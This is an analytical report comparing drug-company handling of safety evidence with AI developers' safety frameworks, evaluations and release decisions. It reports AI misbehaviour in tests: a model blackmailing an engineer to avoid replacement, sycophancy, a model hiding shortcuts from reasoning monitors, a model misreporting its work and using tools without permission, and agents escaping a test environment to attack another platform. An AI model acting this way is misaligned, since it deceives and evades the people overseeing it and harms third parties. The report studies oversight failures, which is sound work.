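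Whether the settlement outweighs what the Sacklers gained from misconduct depends on the rate of return. At 5 percent, it does if misconduct accounted for half or less of the money they kept. At 10 percent, the share must be less than a quarter. They also lost the company, which the table leaves out.

Nobody at the time could be certain of the penalty. Before 2007, courts repeatedly dismissed claims by people who said OxyContin had injured them, because the plaintiffs could not show that Purdue's statements had changed their doctors' decisions. Jones cites several of these cases. If an executive had put the chance of paying at one in two, every percentage in the table would halve.

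The person who makes a decision often doesn't bear the penalty for it. Merck's shareholders bore its fine, more than a decade after VIGOR, and the plea named no executive. Friedman, Udell and Goldenheim were penalized personally, and the ban probably hurt them more than the fine, but they had already earned high salaries for years.

Motivated reasoning weakens deterrence further, because p is the executive's own estimate. Someone convinced that a drug is safe expects no penalty, so even a large one won't deter them. The responsible corporate officer doctrine partly addresses this by giving executives a reason to check what they would rather believe. In 2007 the government told Jones that convicting Purdue's three executives would send the industry "a strong deterrent message". Purdue later admitted to a conspiracy that began in May 2007, the month of the guilty pleas.

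## How AI developers interpret safety evidence about their own models

Companies that develop AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude have more control over the evidence about their products than Merck or Purdue did. Merck needed the FDA's approval to sell Vioxx, but American AI developers mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the public has learned about the risks mainly from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves.

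The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which state what dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. A framework sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger protections. One threshold might be the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The developer then makes a safety determination, a formal judgement that a model falls below a threshold or is safe enough to use or release. The developer usually explains this in a system card, which covers one model, or a risk report, which can cover several.

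The developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and judges the results. Outsiders take part when it invites them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not asked for one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does include a review by Claude, the company's own model, of one of its risk assessments.

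Four patterns from the drug cases could recur under these conditions:

| Pattern | Drug case | What would count as the same pattern in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable measurements outweigh a warning | Merck promoted the stomach results of VIGOR and played down the heart attacks | A developer releases a model because it scored well on tests that could not detect the problem someone had noticed |
| Understated or withheld evidence | Merck's internal count of deaths in its Alzheimer's trials was worse than the one it reported | A developer's private assessment is more worrying than its public one |
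| A convenient explanation | Merck credited naproxen with preventing heart attacks | A developer blames a bad result on the test, without independent evidence |
| Burden of proof | Merck asked for proof of harm before it would warn doctors | A developer treats a danger as absent because no test has demonstrated it |

A pattern can recur without bad faith. In the experiments on self-serving judgement, the auditors and students were trying to be accurate, but their roles still shifted their estimates. Showing a commercial motive requires further evidence, such as a document that links the decision to revenue, as McKinsey's sales plan did for OxyContin. Most evidence about AI developers comes from what they chose to publish or let reviewers publish, so it seldom shows why they made a decision.

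### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later, and described its mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The problem began in training. OpenAI has a model write answers to a prompt, rates them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

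Before the release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried it with those of other users. But some expert testers who had talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI's staff had discussed as a risk but had no test for in the release process. Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had liked it. It later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

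OpenAI's user ratings could not have ruled out sycophancy in the model, because flattery tends to raise ratings. Suppose users approve of 80 percent of the old model's answers, and the new model flatters them more. Approval rises to 84 percent in the 95 percent of conversations where flattery is merely pleasant, and falls to 40 percent in the 5 percent where it does harm. Average approval still rises, to 81.8 percent. OpenAI also used thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to help judge it in the A/B test, so the ratings in the test were not an independent check on the training.

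The same pattern appeared in VIGOR, where Merck got a precise result on stomach problems and a much less welcome one on heart attacks. OpenAI's warning was far weaker, since it came from a few testers' impressions rather than a fivefold difference in a randomised trial. OpenAI also corrected its mistake much faster. By the Sunday after the release it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day. Sycophancy is easier to detect because it shows up in ordinary conversations, whereas a heart attack caused by Vioxx looks like any other heart attack.

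A commercial motive is possible here but not shown. OpenAI's account does not mention revenue, and it is sensible to measure whether people like a product. But people tend to use a product more when they like it, so a company that relies on user approval is partly measuring its own commercial interest. That interest could have affected the decision even if nobody at OpenAI was thinking about money.

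### How fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research

Anthropic has a capability threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. If models help build their successors, they could improve faster than anyone outside the company can assess the risks. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold in force since July 2026 is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

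In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a fuller, private version was less definite and gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

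The private version became known through METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

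The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the uncertainty that Anthropic left out is not. If the true acceleration is spread around an estimate m on a logarithmic scale with standard deviation σ, the chance that it exceeds 2 is

1 − Φ(ln(2 / m) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. METR later published an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for a similar measure. Treated as a 95 percent interval, it gives a σ of about 0.16. With m at 1.97, the chance that the threshold had been passed is then 46 percent. Anthropic would have put it lower, because it thought its estimate was probably too high, but "not yet" sounds much more certain than either figure.

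In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement therefore partly fits the second pattern. Anthropic gave an outside reviewer fuller information than it gave the public, as Merck did with the VIGOR heart attacks, but unlike Merck it let the reviewer publish the difference within three months.

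It isn't clear whether Anthropic would have gained commercially from understating how fast its models were improving. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, proposed an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, worth $58 billion to $64 billion. Some investors would welcome the news that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast, while others would worry about regulation. No one would have welcomed news of Vioxx's heart risk. A commercial motive for the understatement is therefore possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

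### The evidence METR could not publish

METR also made its own estimate. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 it studied Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The individual results varied widely, as Brinsa and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, report:

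| Basis of the estimate | Current pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of combined test scores | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how hard the tasks were | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The ratio depends on the comparator, as it did in VIGOR. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes the later pace look faster. METR used an average of the earlier rate, but the threshold, according to Cotra's summary, uses the fastest sustained earlier rate. If that rate was 20 percent higher than METR's average, an acceleration of 1.9 would count as only about 1.6. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, nevertheless read the results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

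METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR said this left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

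Anthropic's reason has some merit, because if AI-driven research is dangerous, publishing a guide to doing it faster would add to the danger. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. By McCandlish's own account, then, Anthropic has a commercial motive for withholding this evidence as well as a safety reason, and nobody outside the company can weigh the safety reason without seeing the redacted material.

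METR was free to publish its main findings and to state where missing evidence had mattered, so the redactions did not hide an alarming conclusion behind a reassuring one. The findings went beyond what outsiders could have established from released models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of the report, and suggested that Congress demand the full version.

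Anthropic had more power over an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. A right of veto can still influence reviewers who hope to be invited back, as Merck's grants may have influenced academics.

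### Anthropic's statement of 10 November

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated research. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), its grounds were the models it expected to build and its "overall rate of progress", not anything it had seen its existing models do.

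Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Anthropic also acted on an expectation, declaring a threshold met before, in its view, any model had demonstrably crossed it. Merck did the opposite with Vioxx, waiting for a placebo-controlled trial to prove that the drug was harmful.

But the distinction also suited Anthropic, because it let the company acknowledge the danger without attributing it to a model it was selling. Whether the distinction was justified depends on unpublished evidence that METR saw. METR had estimated that the pace was about double the earlier rate by measuring existing models, including unreleased ones, so it is unclear why Anthropic did not also base its decision on what it had observed in current models.

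### Blaming the test

AI tests are often artificial, so a developer can reasonably suspect that a bad result comes from the test rather than the model. Merck's naproxen hypothesis was reasonable in the same way. A developer still needs evidence for its explanation other than the result being explained.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails showing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In 84 percent of runs of one version, it threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic said it had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. It had some evidence that this restriction affected the result, since the model preferred ethical methods, such as pleading with managers, when it had more options.

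A different explanation was that the model had recognised a staged story and played along. Anthropic's researchers tested this in *Agentic Misalignment*, published that June, by asking the model to consider whether the situation was real before it acted. It chose blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was being tested. A model that was only playing along should have chosen blackmail more often when it said it was being tested. The result isn't conclusive, because a model's stated beliefs may not drive its behaviour, but Anthropic had looked for evidence against a comforting explanation and published it. Merck had no comparable trial of naproxen when it announced its explanation.

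Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is closer to the drug cases. A low score on the company's tests would have been reassuring evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, but the model reached the top of the tests' range. This could mean either that it was dangerously capable or that the tests had become too easy. Anthropic took the second view and then based its determination mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

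Tests that every model passes can't show which model is most capable, so Anthropic had a good reason to set them aside, but its survey of 16 staff was not a good replacement. Even if all 16 had answered that the model could not do a researcher's job, the result would still be consistent with 17 percent of all staff thinking that it could, and the staff might be wrong. METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse choice of answers, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a no. This error makes almost no difference to the statistics, but it favoured the reassuring conclusion.

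METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic's conclusion therefore held up better than Merck's did. But METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only the original report. A company can reach the right answer from weak evidence, and it may not notice that the evidence is weak if it hoped for that answer.

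People can also easily believe or dismiss employees' own reports as it suits them. In a LessWrong discussion started by the user wunan, a critic noted that heavy users of Claude at Anthropic had reported a median doubling of their productivity and that the company had little evidence "ruling out" a dramatic acceleration. Someone replied that people overestimate how much AI helps them, as an earlier METR study had found. That study is independent evidence for discounting the reports, but it also counts against using staff opinion as the main proof of safety, as Anthropic did in February.

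By October 2026 employees were reporting in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra argues that a large figure is to be expected. If overall progress has doubled while computing power has grown at its usual rate, she estimates that the software side must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally to that improvement, researchers need a speed-up of roughly

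(2 to 3)² = 4 to 9

and more after several months, because the easiest ideas go first. Her final estimate is about 10. The calculation rests on a simple economic model, but it means that 12 is not obviously absurd.

Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic's August report listed as a limitation that its models might recognise tests more often than the company believed, in which case they might behave well only because they were being watched. A developer that blames the test only when the result is bad repeats Merck's mistake. Anthropic at least acknowledged that good results could also be misleading.

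### "No evidence of danger" and "danger ruled out"

A developer that finds no evidence of danger may have run a good test or a useless one. It can claim to have ruled the danger out only if its tests would probably have found it. Suppose that before testing there is a chance p that a model is dangerous, that the tests detect a dangerous model with probability s, and that they never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the remaining chance of danger is

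p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose two developers each start with a 20 percent chance that their model is dangerous, and their tests, which never flag a safe model, find nothing. If one developer's tests catch nine in ten dangerous models, the chance that its model is dangerous falls to 2.4 percent. If the other's catch only three in ten, the chance falls only to 15 percent. Both developers could truthfully report that they had found no evidence of danger.

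Frameworks divide the burden of proof in different ways. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research can be met by an expectation, without a demonstration. The statement of 10 November shows that Anthropic was prepared to use this cautious rule.

Anthropic moved another threshold in the opposite direction. Its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" people who want to build them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic judges that its models may significantly help such people but do not meet the new threshold. Those models might well have met the old one.

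The new wording may better describe what would make a catastrophe likely, since search engines and textbooks also help people who want to build weapons. But changing a threshold as models approach it is risky for the same reason as changing the rules for counting deaths during a trial: the people making the change already know which version suits them. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if a higher threshold let it sell capable models with fewer restrictions. This may have been a motive, but the change in wording alone does not show that it was.

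Before the April update to GPT-4o, OpenAI's burden of proof depended on the type of harm. The company could block a release over dangers such as help with biological weapons, but it mostly used tests of deception and hallucination (false statements presented as fact) to track progress, and a bad result on those tests did not normally stop a launch. In its account of the update's failure, OpenAI promised to block releases over such behaviour on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when user tests looked good. Under that rule, the testers' unease could have been enough to stop the update, but the wording leaves OpenAI to decide how strong a signal has to be.

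Anthropic and OpenAI have each acted on uncertain evidence at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them. In July 2025 OpenAI also released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, with stronger protections, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The equivalent for Merck would have been an early warning to doctors in 2000. The AI companies' choice was easier because they could add protections and still sell the product.

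Outside reviewers can also slip from one standard to the other. METR accepted Anthropic's February conclusion partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field. The lack of reports is useful evidence if people had tried and would have announced a success, but a developer that automated its own research might well keep quiet about it.

### Google's hidden shortcuts

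In October 2026 Google disclosed that a training error had made one of its models hide more of its shortcuts, which are ways of getting a good score without doing the task properly. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Google had meant to penalise shortcuts but mistakenly applied the penalty to the written reasoning.

The model then discussed fewer shortcuts but took more without mentioning them. A developer looking for good news could have counted only the shortcuts it discussed and reported an improvement, which would have been misleading. Purdue's count of withdrawal cases in its OxyContin trial had a similar flaw.

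Google questioned the apparent improvement and published both the error and its effect. This reverses the first two patterns and shows that a developer with a product to sell can draw unfavorable conclusions from its own evidence. But the disclosure probably did Google little harm, because it concerned a training mistake. A disclosure that threatened a release would be a harder test.

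## How commercial pressure bears on decisions to release AI models

An AI developer that holds back a model loses revenue, as Merck would have by warning doctors about Vioxx, and may also fall behind its rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Vioxx sold unchanged for five years, but an AI model can be outdated within months, so a developer that spends three months on extra safety tests may lose much of the model's commercial life.

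### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

Developers have allowed for this rivalry in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's framework of October 2024 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to stay more protective than the rival.

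The argument that one more poorly protected model adds little risk is sound for some dangers but not for others. If the same criminals would use whichever model is available, a second model makes little difference. Accidents add up, however. Suppose each model has an independent chance q of escaping control and causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of two models does so is

1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q²

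If q is 5 percent, the total is 9.75 percent, so the second model adds almost as much risk as the first.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its framework as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The company kept the appendix in version 3.1 that April. *TIME* reported that Anthropic now promised to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Such a rule allows a developer that believes it is in second place to continue development, however dangerous its models look.

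### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

The February revision also removed Anthropic's best-known commitment. The company wrote in earlier versions that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

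This is the clearest evidence that rivalry has weakened a safety rule, because it comes from the company itself. It doesn't show that Anthropic wanted the revenue, although a developer that falls behind will usually lose revenue too. Anthropic's argument has some merit. If one developer pauses and the others continue, the public still faces most of the danger, and the developer that paused has less influence over the others.

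But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing is costly. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. He thinks blaming competitive pressure alone oversimplifies the decision but "doesn't seem wrong".

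Anthropic gave up the pause but agreed to disclose more. The new policy requires regular risk reports and sets rules for outside review, and METR later used those reports to challenge the company's conclusions. Disclosure lets outsiders see that a developer is taking a risk but, unlike a binding pause, does not stop the developer from taking it.

### What employees told Axios

Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November 2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Her sources, who numbered more than two dozen, described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some sources thought these problems were fixable, while others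 wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the models said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

That fear is a prediction about executives, not evidence of a decision they have made. The sources are anonymous and may be unusually worried. But employees of these companies commonly own shares in them, so many would lose money if their employer held back its best models, which makes them less likely to exaggerate the problem.

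The report also shows that doubts can reach the public much sooner than they did at Merck. Edward Scolnick's emails about Vioxx came out through lawsuits years after he wrote them, while Mills reported AI employees' doubts when the companies were still deciding what to do with the models.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Both companies could cite recent examples.

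### A cancelled release and a delayed training run

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more prone to press ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

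OpenAI acted on test results before anyone outside the company had reported harm, which Merck did not do with the VIGOR trial. But OpenAI had less reason to resist. Merck would have cut sales of a drug that brought in more than $2 billion a year. GPT-6.1 Astra had no customers yet, OpenAI could keep selling its predecessor, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Customers also dislike a model that misreports its work, so the safety problem was partly a product defect, whereas patients could not tell that Vioxx had raised their risk of a heart attack.

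Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, which he called "very substantial" in such a close race. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

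The six-week delay may postpone danger by much less than six weeks. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of its length. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It also leaves out the main purpose of the delay, which was to make the next model safer and harder to steal.

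Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Merck's shares fell by 27 percent on the day it withdrew Vioxx. One morning's trading can't show why investors bought, and Anthropic was delaying a future product, whereas Merck was withdrawing a current one. But the rise suggests that this act of caution cost Anthropic little in the stock market.

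### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for evaluators to work inside every leading AI company, as supervisors do in some banks. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

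| Evaluators | What they can see | What they can publish | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Roughly what an employee can | Their own conclusions, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Nothing |
| Four organisations, at OpenAI | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Their own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay | Nothing |

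Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. METR was also free to tell readers of its November assessment how much evidence Anthropic had redacted. Readers of the VIGOR article were not told about the three missing heart attacks.

Delaying a critical report could be more damaging than redacting it. If a better model replaces the current one within a few months, even a short delay could mean the report comes out after the release it was meant to inform.

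In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The essay was written before Anthropic published its terms. It quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

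The most serious point is that Anthropic can revoke an evaluator's access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment, so it meets the financial test better than most of the academics who worked on Vioxx. But it can't do this work without access, which Anthropic controls, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

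### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A state government can demand documents that a company does not want to share. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026.

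California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models were dangerous but removed safeguards while testing them. It alleges that OpenAI then ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions.

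These allegations are unproven, and the state makes them "based on information and belief". OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

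One allegation resembles Merck's two counts of the deaths in its Alzheimer's trials. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap could reflect concealment, but it could also reflect different definitions or incidents that OpenAI was still investigating. A list with the date and severity of each incident would help show which, but according to the complaint, OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about all of them.

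The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with any profits from the alleged practices. With two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000 if a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled users separately. Internal documents may matter more than the money. To show that growth took priority over safety, California will need records, like those from Merck and Purdue, that connect decisions about testing to commercial goals.

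### Missing placebo groups and uncounted victims

APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial, eventually settled the argument over Vioxx. Nobody can run such a trial for the most serious dangers of AI, because there is no second world without the model to compare with ours, and a catastrophe that has never happened has no measurable rate. This makes suppression of safety signals about these dangers more likely, because a developer can believe a reassuring explanation for years without facing a decisive result.

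For everyday misbehaviour, the difference works the other way. A developer can give a new model and its predecessor the same tasks and compare the results, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. It can also repeat a test cheaply. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent conversations is about

e^(−n/10,000)

With 30,000 conversations, that is 5 percent. A developer can run that many automatically, whereas Merck would have had to follow thousands of patients for a year to detect a doubling of heart attacks. Bad results come quickly, before the developer has billions in sales to protect, and are harder to dismiss as chance. This advantage disappears if the model detects that it is being tested.

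Victims of AI models are also harder to count than victims of Vioxx or OxyContin. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that some people have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to delusions, suicides or violent crimes. But a near miss in a laboratory has no victims, so there are few plaintiffs. A company that expects no lawsuits has less reason to fear the kind of penalties that Merck and Purdue eventually faced, and is therefore more likely to suppress safety signals.

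Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent against very large harms. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and the developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It would therefore have a financial reason to spend only $1 billion on prevention worth $10 billion to society. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability vital but insufficient on its own, and quotes Amodei's view that the law should combine liability with regulation.

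### Release without approval

As of December 2026, no federal law requires an American developer to get approval before it releases a model. This removes one reason to suppress a bad test result, because the developer has no approval to lose by reporting it. But the developer can also skip the test. Merck could not have sold Vioxx without running trials, and critics later used data from those trials against the company. On balance, the lack of an approval stage probably makes it more likely that a safety signal goes unnoticed, because courts and reviewers cannot find results from a test that nobody ran.

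Researchers disagree about whether drug approval is a good model for regulating AI. *Safe before sale* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on the FDA to argue that developers of the most capable models should have to show that the models are safe. Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They point out that a regulator would struggle to define the product, that nobody can yet put reliable probabilities on many of the harms, and that several companies may share responsibility for one system.

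Defining the product is a real problem. A Vioxx tablet was the same in 2004 as in 1999, but OpenAI's April 2025 update changed how GPT-4o behaved without changing its name. A regulator that had approved the original would have had to decide whether to approve the update too. The drug cases also suggest that an AI regulator would need to require new tests after release as well as before it. Approval gave OxyContin's untested claim about abuse the authority of an official label, and the FDA had few powers over a drug already on sale.

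Amodei proposes letting the government block both the release of a dangerous model and its training or use inside the company. Lifland agrees, but warns that such decisions will be disputed because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. He still thinks giving the government this power is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

### Developers that advertise danger

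An AI developer has less reason to hide evidence of a dangerous ability than Merck had to hide Vioxx's link to heart attacks, because such evidence can attract customers and investors. A model that is good enough at hacking to be dangerous, for example, is also good at finding flaws in a customer's software. AI developers regularly warn that their technology could be catastrophic, and Amodei notes that Anthropic's warnings have led to accusations of hype.

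Evidence that a developer can't control its model has no such appeal, because it suggests that the product is unreliable and that the company's assurances are worth little. California's complaint draws this distinction, alleging that OpenAI warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while misleading the public about its own safeguards. The incentive to advertise danger therefore makes a company less likely to suppress evidence of what its model can do, but not evidence that its safeguards have failed. General warnings may even help hide specific failures, because a company that talks openly about catastrophe seems candid.

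### Models that never go on sale

When Merck withdrew Vioxx, patients stopped taking it, but a developer that cancels a model's release can still use the model to write code or conduct research. The model can also cause harm during testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe whether or not a model was released, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

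Internal use makes suppression more likely. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model or report its faults, so they learn about problems mainly from the developer, its evaluators, employees who talk to reporters, or victims such as Hugging Face. A developer can also win credit for caution by cancelling a release while still using the model to speed up its research. Some of the people Mills spoke to were debating whether to reserve the strongest models for internal use. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but fewer people would be able to notice a failure.

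To begin addressing this, Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that if the practice continued as AI took over more research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by about two months. Both estimates are very uncertain, but even the shorter wait would do more to postpone danger than the six-week training delay.

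### Rivalry as a safety argument

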